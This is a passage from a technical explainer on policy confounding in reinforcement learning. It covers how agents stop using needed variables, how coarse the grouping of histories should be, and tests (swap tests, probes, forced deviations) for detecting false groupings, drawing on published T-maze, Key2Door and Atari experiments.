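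A designer can run the same check on any agent by recording its recent experience. For each variable on the task's list, the designer takes visits that agree on all the other inputs and calculates the share in which the variable has its less common value. A share near zero means that the policy is hiding the variable there, although a variable that never changes in the recordings, like the row in Diversion, will also show a share of zero. The other inputs should include ones that seem irrelevant, such as clocks, because they can also reveal a needed variable. This check needs only the agent's data. It shows where a network could drop a variable without raising its training error, but a separate test of the network's outputs is needed to find out whether it has.

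### Why a network would stop using the signal

Weak training pressure to keep the signal doesn't by itself make a value network drop it. As in the key task, a network that has already learned both values makes no error on the green arrivals that remain in the data, so it will stop using the signal only if something other than those arrivals changes it.

Continued updates to the policy are one candidate. A policy network can raise the probability of a good action indefinitely without reaching 1, so it goes on changing after the values are exact. Let the log-odds of entering the green goal be:

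z = w₁ × (next to the green goal) + w₂ × (signal was green)

Each bracket is 1 or 0. Suppose the agent has learned w₁ = −2 and w₂ = 4. After a green signal z is 2, and after a purple signal it is −2, so the agent usually enters in the first case and usually turns back in the second. From then on, it meets only green arrivals. Each one pushes both weights up by the same amount:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Chance of entering after green | Chance of entering after purple |
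|---|---|---|
| −2, 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 0, 6 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1, 7 | 99.97% | 73% |

Every update was correct for the history that produced it, but the agent has still lost the ability to turn back. The process gradually slows down. For a given difference in action values, the average update is about 40 times smaller at 99.8% than at 88%.

Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages they train on to a standard size in every batch, which may offset part of that slowdown. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the agent expected. Suau suspects that the rescaling explains why PPO agents lose needed variables. In the 2025 experiments, PPO agents trained without it coped much better when they started Key2Door from an unusual cell.

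Weight decay, the penalty that shrinks all weights, can also erode the distinction, as in the key task. Suau and colleagues do not list it among their PPO settings, so it is a less likely cause of their results. Random variation between batches is another possible cause. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports that this noise draws large networks towards simpler ones, in which some units vanish or duplicate others. This might remove an input that no longer helps, but the paper did not study policy confounding. The noise also requires some remaining error, because a batch in which every prediction is exact produces no update.

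The evidence for the fading is much firmer than for any of these causes. Suau and colleagues tracked their PPO agents during training and found that the signal's influence near the end of the upper path rose at first and later disappeared. They did not test their suggestion that the agents "forgot" why the signal mattered.

Research on agents that learn one task after another gives this suggestion some support. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to park a car at right angles to the road for 500,000 steps, then switched them to diagonal parking. PPO lost the earlier skill after the switch. Soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that trains on stored experience, kept it until around step 1.25 million, by which time new samples were replacing the old ones. So an agent can forget what it learned when it loses the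 relevant data. But these agents switched to a new task, which produces large errors that overwrite old weights, while the T-maze agent keeps doing a task it has already mastered.

Other results point the opposite way. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents to reach one kind of object in a maze and then another. After the second stage, the agents still favoured features of the first object, even those the second lacked. A network can evidently keep using a feature that no longer helps it get reward. In these mazes, though, that feature was usually absent from later training. The T-maze signal is still among the inputs when the agent reaches the goal, so updates there can change how the network responds to it.

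*Retaining by Doing* (2025) and *RL's Razor* (2025) both found that language models forget fewer of their existing abilities when they train on their own outputs than when they imitate fixed examples. *RL's Razor* links this to on-policy training keeping a model closer to its starting point. These results are compatible with on-policy data doing worse in Suau and colleagues' study, because the studies compared on-policy data with different alternatives. The language model studies compared a model's own outputs with outside examples of a new task, while Suau and colleagues compared an agent's latest experience with a store that also included its earlier, more varied experience.

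### Conditions that raise the risk

Several conditions make it more likely that a network will drop a needed variable, and they often occur together:

- *Shared parameters.* Updates from green arrivals can change a network's output for purple ones.
- *Narrow data.* If the training data cover few distinct paths, more variables become redundant on those paths.
- *On-policy learning.* Counterexamples disappear from the data as soon as the current policy stops producing them.
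- *Near-deterministic behaviour.* An agent that hardly ever deviates produces few counterexamples. Fixed starting positions and moves that always succeed have the same effect.

Batch size also matters. Suppose an on-policy agent collects 128 steps between updates, the setting that Suau and colleagues used for PPO. A batch of that size covers 16 direct runs through the maze, about 8 of which reach the green goal. If 1% of arrivals at the green goal follow a purple signal, 92% of batches contain no such arrival. At the same rate, a store of 100,000 steps would contain about 60, plus any left over from early exploration.

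Suau and colleagues suggest that if the problem starts early, before the agent has settled on a good route, it may stop the agent from finding a better policy. Even a fixed random policy can create correlations, as the Key2Door figures show.

### Correlations that the learner did not create

Policy confounding is easy to mix up with other problems in which an agent relies on the wrong variable. They differ in where the correlation comes from, which affects what a designer can do about it:

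| Problem | Source of the correlation | Could different behaviour in the same training environment break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy confounding | The learner's own policy | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation, in the standard examples | The design of the training levels | No, if every level has the same pattern |
| Causal confusion in imitation | The demonstrator's behaviour | Yes, but the learner has only recordings |
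| Hidden confounding in recorded data | Something the demonstrator saw and the learner can't see | Yes, if the learner acts for itself |

**Goal misgeneralisation** occurs when an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a version of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. More exploration during training could not have revealed the mistake, because the coin was never anywhere else. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

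Goal misgeneralisation is a kind of failure and policy confounding is a cause, so the categories overlap. A maze agent that slips on the ice and then walks efficiently to the wrong goal arguably shows both.

Rare counterexamples are as easy to neglect here as in the T-maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training levels of which only a fraction α distinguish the true goal from a substitute. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most α on average, so training that stops within α of the optimal return may produce such an agent. In two of the paper's three environments, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels failed until about 10% of the levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough.

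Abdel Sadek and colleagues still call goal misgeneralisation an open problem. Part of the difficulty is predicting which feature an agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young, however, trained 108 agents in comparable mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

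**Causal confusion.** De Haan and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to drive by copying an expert and can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake only when the light is already on, so it predicts the recorded driver's actions well but drives badly. In a driving study they cite, a network given the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without them. But the network with past positions drove 145 units of distance on average, compared with 269 for the other, and had nearly twice as many collisions.

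A common remedy is to remove the misleading input, as in covering the dashboard. Removing the clock would also work in "watch the time", but the remedy wouldn't work in the T-maze, because the misleading variable there is the agent's location, which the agent needs.

Causal confusion is not solved either. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the existing solutions as heuristic or specific to one environment. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, add that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works in another, and that some researchers blame a general shift between the expert's situations and the learner's rather than causal confusion. They train a small network to correct a robot's actions, using a human operator's interventions. If the network receives the robot's intended action as input, it can cancel that action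 and try to learn the whole task from scratch. They removed this input, and with two hours of human data their method raised the success rate on a socket-insertion task from 10% to 53%.

With hidden confounding, the learner never observes a variable it needs, whereas in policy confounding it observes the variable but stops using it. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) studies such learners. In one example, an expert plays the video game Pong with a full view of the screen, and the learner gets recordings in which the opponent is masked. The expert hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so central shots look better to the learner than they are.

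Training can introduce the same problem by cutting histories into short segments. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the omitted part can influence both the actions in a segment and the rewards that follow. If a T-maze agent remembers the signal but trains on segments that start after it, entering the green goal always appears to give a reward of +1. Those segments don't show that the agent's choice depended on the signal.

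## Choosing how coarse the grouping should be

Policy confounding is a reason to keep distinctions that look unnecessary in training. But an agent can learn only about the groups it visits, which is a reason to drop as many distinctions as possible. If episodes can be any length, there are infinitely many possible histories, and a training run contains only a finite number of them.

In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) consider an agent that acts almost optimally after histories it met in training and arbitrarily after any other. Let u be the share of its visits that are to unfamiliar histories, with later steps weighted less. If the agent acts exactly optimally after familiar histories, its loss is at most u × V_max / (1 − γ), where V_max is the highest possible value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and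 rewards between 0 and 1, V_max is 10. The bound is 5 when 5% of visits are unfamiliar. At 10% it is 10, which guarantees nothing because the loss can never exceed V_max. If the agent instead groups histories into a finite number of groups, it can in principle visit every group in training and know how to act after any history.

### Averaging errors over visits

The older worst-case bounds judge a grouping by its worst state. Mustakim and Lehnert average the errors over visits instead. Under a policy π, the weight of a history h and an action a is:

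d^π(h, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^(t−1) Pr(h_t = h, a_t = a)

The sum runs over all time steps t, and the weights of all pairs add up to 1. A grouping is a *successor-weighted model reduction* if the error in the reward and the total error in the probabilities of reaching each group are both small when averaged under these weights.

Their example is an infinite chain of cells with a reward at the left end. The agent starts some distance away, sees an arrow pointing left, and then sees nothing more until it reaches the reward. The grouping has two abstract states, one for the end cell and one for everything else.

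Moving left always ends the episode from the cell beside the reward and never from any other cell. Whatever single probability the model gives for the episode ending, its total error is at least 1 (out of a possible 2) in some cell, so the grouping fails a worst-case standard. But an agent that walks straight to the reward from ten cells away makes only one of its ten moves from the cell beside it, and discounting further reduces that move's weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the model's probability set to the weighted average, about 0.06, the average error is about 0.15.

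The small model's drawback is that its values are inaccurate. If the reward is 1, it assigns every cell a value of 0.39, which is right for the starting cell but much too low for the cell beside the reward, whose value is 1. Grouping by action values would have kept those two cells separate, but the agent can choose the best move without separating them, since that move is always left.

However, this definition doesn't count errors in predictions about actions the policy never takes. If a policy always moves left, the model's predictions about moving right could be badly wrong without affecting either average.

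### The bound on test loss

Mustakim and Lehnert close the gap by using the visits of two policies. In their setting, training and testing take place in the same environment but begin from different starting states, possibly with no histories in common. Let π^φ be the best policy for the grouped model of the training task, and π\* the best policy for the real test task. With J for the expected return under the test starts, their main theorem is:

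J(π\*) − J(π^φ) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_d [ e_r + (γ/2) V_max e_p + o_r + (γ/2) V_max o_p ]

The sum has one term for π\* and one for π^φ, and the errors in each term are averaged over that policy's test visits. The first two errors, e_r for rewards and e_p for transitions, make up the *approximation error*, which is the mismatch between the real test task and its grouped model. The other two, o_r and o_p, make up the *out-of-distribution estimation error*, which is the mismatch between the grouped models of the training and test tasks.

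The bound must include both policies because errors along the best policy's path can make the agent underrate that path, and errors along the agent's own path can make it overrate the actions it is about to take.

This bound doesn't grow with the number of states, unlike the older bound for approximately Markov groupings. Part of the improvement comes from measuring the total transition error instead of the error for each group. The bound is still loose, since in the chain example the transition error of 0.15 alone contributes about 13 to it, while the best policy earns only 0.39 from that start. The theorem is more useful for identifying which errors matter than for guaranteeing performance.

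Mustakim and Lehnert list four types of error that can lead to bad actions in testing:

| Type | What goes wrong | Effect of adding groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The grouping merges histories that need different actions | Usually falls |
| 2 | The agent has too few training steps to learn about every group | Rises |
| 3 | The test starts lead to groups that the agent rarely or never visited in training | Can rise |
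| 4 | The grouped training and test tasks have different rewards or transitions | Depends on what the new groups distinguish |

Types 3 and 4 can remain even if the agent learns the training task perfectly. An extreme case of Type 4 is an agent that has learned long division and now has to navigate.

### The warm-cold experiment

To illustrate the trade-off, Mustakim and Lehnert use a version of the children's game "hot and cold". An agent on an infinite grid moves up, down, left or right in search of a goal. It never sees its position, only "warm" after a move that brings it closer to the goal and "cold" after a move that takes it farther away. A vertical move and a horizontal move usually reveal the general direction of the goal, so eight groups, one for each direction, are enough for nearly optimal play from any distance.

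The experiment grouped histories by their last k steps. Each step combines one of four moves with one of two observations, so there are up to 8^k groups: 64 for two steps, 4,096 for four and more than 16 million for eight.

A program enumerated the histories that can arise from starts within three steps of the goal. For each k-step ending, it used the true positions to count how often each action was optimal. The agent then chose each action with probability proportional to its count, or at random if the program had no entry for the current ending. This involved no neural network or trial-and-error learning. Type 2 errors can't occur because the program covers everything within its horizon.

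In the tests, the agent started from every cell at a fixed distance, such as 10, 50 or 100 steps, and made five walks of at most 500 steps from each. From 50 steps away, it made far more suboptimal moves with k = 1 or 2 than with k = 4, because endings that short often fail to reveal the direction. With k above 4, it made more mistakes again, almost all of them on endings with no entry. It still made few mistakes when it found an entry.

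Long endings fail because they carry information about distance as well as direction. An agent that starts three steps from the goal can't see "warm" ten times in a row unless it first walks far away from the goal, while an efficient agent that starts 50 steps away routinely sees this.

When the agent started its test walks from the same points as in training, its mistakes fell to about two per walk, roughly the number it needs to find its direction. When it started farther away, it made more mistakes in total, but not more in proportion to the distance.

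These failures are unusually severe because the agent chooses at random after an unfamiliar ending. A table could fall back on the last four steps instead, and a network would probably give an output close to its output for similar endings. The experiment therefore measures how much a fine grouping hurts when nothing learned in one group carries over to another, and a network with a long window might do much better.

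### Remembering a sign

In Mustakim and Lehnert's second example, the goal is in the middle of a line. At the start, the agent sees a sign pointing towards the goal, and after that it gets only blank observations. It trains from one starting cell on each side of the goal and is tested from cells farther out. Grouping histories by which sign the agent saw takes three groups, including one for the goal, and works from any distance. An agent that uses its full history soon does no better than choosing at random, because training contained no histories that long. The three groups wouldn't help if every training start were on the same side, because the agent would never have seen the other sign.

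The four-step window that worked best in the warm-cold game would soon no longer include the sign. The agent's own recent moves would provide the same information, but only until something pushed the agent the other way.

*Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) is about tasks of this kind, in which only a few past observations matter but they are far apart in time. A window long enough to cover them all also includes everything in between. A memory that kept only the sign would make fewer distinctions but would still make the one the agent needs.

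### What the U-shaped curve assumes

Mustakim and Lehnert generalise the trade-off in a corollary. With n groups, |A| actions and T training steps, the test loss is at most proportional to:

1/n^|A| + (1 − u)ε + u + B, where u = (n − 1)/(T + n − 1)

The first term is the approximation error, u is the expected share of test visits that fall in groups the agent never visited in training, ε is the error for groups it did visit, and B covers Type 4 errors. As n grows, the first term falls and u rises, so the total is U-shaped.

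The formula for u rests on the strong assumption that every way of dividing visits among the n groups is equally likely, and that training and testing each draw their own division at random. Under this uniform prior, a group's share of visits, p, has density (n − 1)(1 − p)^(n−2). The chance of missing that group in T independent draws is (1 − p)^T, which averages to (n − 1)/(T + n − 1).

Real visits, however, depend on the agent's policy and the layout of the environment, and each step depends on the one before. The prior also makes u depend only on the number of groups, so a grouping that drops a clock gets the same u as one that drops the signal in the T-maze if both have the same number of groups.

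The falling side of the U is less secure than the corollary suggests. The lemma behind it derives an error of n^(−1/|A|) for rewards, which falls much more slowly than 1/n^|A|, and one of n^(−1/(n|A|)) for transitions. With four actions and 1,000 training steps, and leaving out constant factors, the terms are:

| Groups | Share of test visits to unseen groups | Approximation term in the corollary | Reward term in the lemma | Transition term in the lemma |
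|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 10⁻⁴ | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9% | 10⁻⁸ | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 10⁻¹² | 0.18 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.10 | 0.9998 |

The reward term falls as groups are added, but halving it takes 16 times as many groups. The transition term rises towards 1. A rise makes sense because a model with a single group has no transition error (every move leads back to the same group), and each split adds a prediction that could be wrong. It is still reasonable to expect a U-shape, and the warm-cold game produces one, but the proof doesn't establish it in general or locate its lowest point.

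### History length in trained networks

Robots that learn by imitating demonstrations provide some evidence of how trained networks handle longer histories. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) describes substantial drops in performance as the history grows, and attributes them partly to misleading features in past observations. *BPP* (2026) raises the same concern and gives the robot a few key frames from its history instead of all of it.

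Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, found that the problem is less general. They trained close to 200 policies with different history lengths, amounts of data and network designs. In a simple lifting task, longer histories never lowered performance. In two harder tasks that don't need memory, longer histories lowered performance when the policies were trained on half the usual amount of data, and the drop shrank as data increased.

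Another task did need memory, because the robot had to push a block to the centre, move away, and push it back to where it came from. With half the usual data, policies with long histories still did worse than those with short ones. The long-history policies that managed the pushing usually returned the block to the correct place, so the failures came mainly from the pushing rather than memory. With the usual amount of data or more, longer histories helped.

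The network's design also mattered, as one transformer design from earlier work failed badly on the pushing task. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this could explain some of the earlier pessimism. Training a single policy on a mix of history lengths also let long-history policies match the best short-history ones with half the data.

With enough data, a network with a long window can learn to ignore inputs it doesn't need, but more data won't help it distinguish variables that always agree in the demonstrations.

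### When a small grouping only looks exact

The case for small groupings seems to conflict with Suau and colleagues' finding that their agents failed because they ignored too much, but this apparent conflict comes from judging a grouping by the wrong visits. The two settings are similar. Suau and colleagues treat out-of-trajectory generalisation as a special case of out-of-distribution generalisation in which the environment stays the same and only the agent's path changes. Mustakim and Lehnert's tests fit that description because they change only where the agent starts.

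In an example from Mustakim and Lehnert, the agent in the infinite chain always walks right, away from the reward. It never receives any reward, so a model that puts the whole task into one state predicts all its experience perfectly, and both average errors are zero under that policy's weights. But the bound also uses the test visits of the best policy, which walks left to the reward, where the one-state model is wrong.

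In the T-maze, an agent that groups histories by location alone makes an error that shows up in its own test visits. When a test starts this agent near the beginning of the lower path with a green signal, it walks on to the purple goal, where its model wrongly predicts +1. The best policy turns back to the green goal, where the prediction of +1 is correct, so its visits don't reveal the error.

This is a Type 4 error, since the group's average reward differs between training and testing. The corollary has no formula for how B changes with the number of groups, but here splitting the group by signal would remove the error. The new group, "lower path, green signal", might then have no training visits, which would be a Type 3 error. That is an improvement, because the agent would have no estimate instead of a wrong one, and more varied training can supply the missing estimate.

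Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, provide evidence that the choice of groups matters even when their number is fixed. In one task, an agent in a three-by-three grid earns a reward by entering the right-hand column. Moving right is always best, so one group is enough. In a second task, the reward is in a different column and a barrier has moved. The single group fails because the agent has to know which column it is in. Three groups, one per column, work in both tasks, but three groups formed by row would fail in the second.

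Lehnert and colleagues then enumerated all 21,147 ways to group nine states. They selected the top 5% by reward earned in one task and the top 5% by accuracy in predicting sequences of rewards. On other tasks, the groupings selected for predictive accuracy earned more reward on average than those selected for reward. The same was true when only groupings with exactly three groups were allowed, although the advantage shrank in mazes where any such grouping loses information about the agent's position.

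Whether a grouping is safe depends on which distinctions it drops and where the agent will go, not just on its size. A designer can start from the list of variables the task requires, then write down the starting states and disturbances the agent may face in use. For each candidate grouping, the designer can estimate the reward and transition errors from those starts, both on the trained agent's visits and on those of the best available alternative, such as a planner with access to the full state. The true weights for these errors depend on the best policy for the test, which nobody knows in advance, so a low error on these visits is evidence of safety but not a guarantee.

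If several groupings have similarly low errors on both sets of visits, the one with the fewest groups is usually best, because the agent will have more experience of each group. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* sets a similar target, the coarsest grouping in which histories in the same group still have similar action values.

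## Testing which histories a trained agent treats alike

A designer can choose a network's inputs but has to measure which of them affect its outputs after training. There are several ways to test this, and an agent can pass one test and fail another. The simplest is to change one input and compare the outputs. Another is to look for a variable in the network's internal state, and a third is to put the agent in situations it normally avoids.

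### Swapping one variable

The swap test takes an input that the agent might receive, changes one variable, holds the rest fixed and runs the network on both versions. A policy network then gives two lists of action probabilities, P before the swap and P′ after it. Researchers often compare them by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ P′) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / P′(a))

The sum runs over the actions. It is 0 if the two lists match and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

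Suppose a T-maze agent next to the green goal enters it with probability 0.95 and turns back with probability 0.05. If swapping the signal changes these to 0.90 and 0.10, the divergence is small:

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0514 − 0.0347 ≈ 0.017 nats

If the swap changes them to 0.20 and 0.80, the divergence is 1.480 − 0.139 ≈ 1.34 nats, about 80 times as large.

The KL divergence depends on which list comes first, and reversing the second comparison gives 1.91. It can also be large when the agent's preferred action stays the same and small when that action changes. Going from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.60, 0.40) gives 0.50 nats, while going from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) gives only 0.0008, so it helps to record the most probable action as well. For a value network, the tester can compare the estimates directly.

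A low divergence is a fault only where the variable should matter. The signal in the T-maze matters next to a goal, for example, but the lamp in the key task never matters. A low divergence can also mean that the network gets the same information from another input. If a tone always accompanied the signal, the tester would have to swap both.

Some swaps create impossible inputs. In the "watch the time" grid, an agent ten cells from the start can't have a step count of 1. The network will still produce an output, but the agent will never have to act on it. The T-maze doesn't have this problem, because an agent can take the upper path after a purple signal, even if a trained one rarely does.

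A safer method is to generate the second input by starting a new run with the other signal, forcing the same moves and recording what the network receives. Recurrent networks need this replay anyway, because changing an early observation affects every later memory state.

Suau and colleagues ran the swap test on their PPO agents in the T-maze. They switched the signal from green to purple in the agent's stack of ten observations and measured the divergence at every cell except the goals. Before training, the signal had almost no influence, with divergences on the order of one millionth. After 10,000 steps, it had a large influence in the top right cell. Its influence there had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while its influence at the starting cell kept growing. They also ran the test with the signal switched from purple to green.

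This sequence is more informative than the final result. An untrained network also barely responds to the signal, so low divergence at the end of training could mean that the agent never learned to use it. The result at 10,000 steps shows that the agent had learned to use it by then.

Suau repeated the test in 2025, averaging over 100 episodes in the T-maze. By 100,000 steps, PPO agents trained on raw action values largely ignored the signal except at the start, and their routes had become almost fixed. After 10,000 steps, similar agents in the Diversion grid ignored the row they were in.

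### Gradients and saliency maps

Swapping is harder when the agent sees images, because a variable such as "the enemy's position" covers many pixels. A common alternative uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, add up these gradients for each past observation and divide by the total for the episode to get each observation's share of the influence on the current value estimate or action.

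Wang and colleagues built ten games, each in a fully observable and a partially observable version, and trained agents with seven kinds of memory. In the fully observable versions, the latest screen contains everything the agent needs, so nearly all the influence should come from the end of the episode, but it was spread across the whole episode for every kind of memory and every game. The networks were separating histories that they could safely treat alike, which is the opposite of a false grouping. This also causes problems, since the team found that unfamiliar observations could disturb an agent's actions long afterwards.

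A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. It can be close to zero even where a full swap would change the action, for instance if a unit in the network is saturated.

Researchers also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to influence the output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) that explanations based on these maps are often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing the hypotheses by changing the game the agent plays.

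*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on PPO agents that played Pong. Saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a competent player. But the agents were using the enemy's paddle to estimate the ball's height, which works because the enemy follows the ball. Researchers could see the mistake only when they hid the enemy or changed how it moved.

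### Reading a variable from the hidden state

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a variable from a network's internal state, without changing the network. If it predicts the variable on new runs much better than guessing, the internal state contains information about that variable.

The agent may still not use that information. If the two-weight function for the T-maze has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, a probe on its two inputs could read the signal perfectly, but the function's output would not depend on the signal.

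Penzkofer, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, provide an example with numbers. Their agents played MemoryS11, a grid world similar to the T-maze. The agent has to find out whether the target is a ball or a key, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at the end. The researchers compared CORA, their own design, with agents that use a recurrent memory called Mamba2. They ran five trained agents of each kind in 1,000 environments and recorded the final hidden states. A linear probe trained on 80% of these and tested on the rest gave these results:

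| Agent | Probe accuracy | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner object | 51.6% | – |
| Mamba2 | 79.3% | 0.760 |
| CORA | 98.8% | 0.957 |

A fixed formula updates CORA's memory at each step by fading the old memory by 5% and adding the new observation. Training doesn't alter the formula, so the memory would contain the target object even if the trained layers ignored it. CORA's return is better evidence that it uses the object, because an agent without memory chose at random and scored about 0.5.

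By the final step the agent has already chosen an object, so a probe at that point might detect the choice rather than the memory of the target. The close match between accuracy and return is consistent with both explanations. A probe halfway down the corridor would distinguish them.

Policy confounding can also mislead a probe. On a trained agent's usual routes through the T-maze, a probe could learn to predict the signal's colour from the agent's location and score 100%, even if the agent's memory no longer contained the signal. To avoid this, the tester needs runs in which each signal is equally common at each location, which means forcing the agent, in half of them, onto the path it usually takes for the other signal.

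A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. A larger probe might find it, but could also compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the network. To check whether the agent uses a variable that the probe can read, the tester can shift the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the action changes. This amounts to a swap test inside the network, and it can also create impossible states.

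### Forcing the agent off its usual path

The third test measures how the agent acts when something forces it to depart from its usual behavior. A test for policy confounding must use new situations that could have occurred in training, because if the agent fails in one that could not have, its own policy may not be the reason.

Suau and colleagues designed three grids for this test. The ice in the Frozen T-Maze is new to the agent, but an agent in the original maze could have made the same crossing between the paths through its own moves.

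In the original version of **Key2Door**, the corridor with the key and the door, the agent sees only its location, so it has to work out from its past locations whether it has the key. In training it always starts in the leftmost cell. On its usual route it has the key by the third cell, and from there it can ignore its earlier locations. In the test it starts in the second-to-last cell without the key. An agent that treats "near the door" as "has the key" walks straight to the door and gets no reward.

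In Suau's 2025 version, the agent can see whether it has the key. The cells run from 0 to 6, and the agent starts in cell 2 during training and in cell 6 during the test. With a penalty of 0.01 per move, fetching the key from cell 0 and then opening the door takes 13 moves from cell 6 and returns 0.87, while walking straight to the door returns −0.01.

Diversion is a grid with two rows and seven columns, and its best route stays in the top row. The agent sees eight binary digits, seven for its column and one for its row. In the test, a diversion sign blocks the way and forces the agent into the bottom row. An agent that ignores the row digit will then act as if it were still in the top row.

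### The comparison of PPO and DQN

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents with 10 random seeds in each grid and tested them at intervals during training in both the original and the modified versions. The same pattern appeared in all three grids. PPO's return in the modified version rose at first, along with its training return, but fell once the agent settled on a particular path, while its training return stayed high. DQN reached the best possible return in both versions and kept it long after its policy had stopped changing.

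The results are learning curves, and the reward rules help in interpreting their scale. In the T-maze, reaching the correct goal in eight moves returns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, while reaching the wrong goal in eight moves returns −1.8. An agent that takes eight moves and picks each goal half the time averages −0.8.

An average of −0.8 over 10 seeds could also mean that five agents are always right and five always wrong. Anyone running this kind of test should look at each seed separately, because designers usually deploy a single trained agent.

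Like the early peak in the swap test, the early rise in PPO's test return shows that the agents could handle the deviation at one stage of training and later lost the ability. DQN's success shows that a network that sees a stack of past observations can solve the modified tasks. In 2025, Suau lengthened the stack for the T-maze to 30 observations, and PPO agents trained on raw action values still did badly on the ice, so a short window is unlikely to be the main cause of the failure.

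PPO and DQN differ in what they learn as well as in the data they learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause. DQN stopped exploring after 20,000 steps, but its store of 100,000 steps kept samples from the exploration phase long afterwards. When the store held only 10,000 steps, DQN's return on the ice fell too, which suggests that the difference came from the data rather than the algorithm.

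### Earlier evidence from games and simulated robots

Suau and colleagues cite several older studies as early signs of policy confounding. These studies used larger environments than the three grids, but some are more directly relevant to false groupings than others.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) measured how well memorised action sequences can score in deterministic Atari games. Their algorithm, the Brute, stores every history separately and mostly repeats the best sequence found so far.

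They then introduced "sticky actions", in which the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at each step. These are average scores after 50 million frames:

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
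| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's collapse shows that a high score in the original games didn't require responding to the screen. The Brute doesn't group histories, so its collapse isn't an example of false grouping. The DQN agents in the last column also trained with sticky actions, so their result doesn't show how an agent trained without that noise would perform under it.

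*An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for simulated robots. Simple oscillators that move the joints in a fixed rhythm, without using any observations, performed respectably in five walking and running tasks. A good score in these tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent distinguishes the states it should.

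In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving forward, and tested them on 11 new levels. Saliency maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen and background objects such as clouds.

In the first of two follow-up experiments, agents that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. In the second, covering the scoreboard during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. Together these results are good evidence that the scoreboard was a harmful shortcut. The only evidence that the clouds were one too comes from the saliency maps. The test levels were also new to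 the agents, so the results don't show how the agents would do on a different path through a familiar level.

**Taking over from another agent.** Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots, with ten agents for each combination of robot and algorithm. They then started each agent from the middle of another agent's successful run. To choose the starting states, they recorded 200 runs per agent, kept the 100 with the highest returns and sampled five states from each of those runs. An agent failed if the robot fell or the simulator otherwise ended the run.

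The "own" columns give the failure rate when agents continued from their own states. The "others'" columns give the rate for states from agents trained with the same algorithm but a different seed:

| Robot | PPO, own | PPO, others' | SAC, own | SAC, others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
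| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The off-policy soft actor-critic (SAC) did better than PPO on all four robots. Lan and colleagues think this is probably because SAC rewards varied actions. The four-legged Ant is hard to knock over, which may explain its low failure rates.

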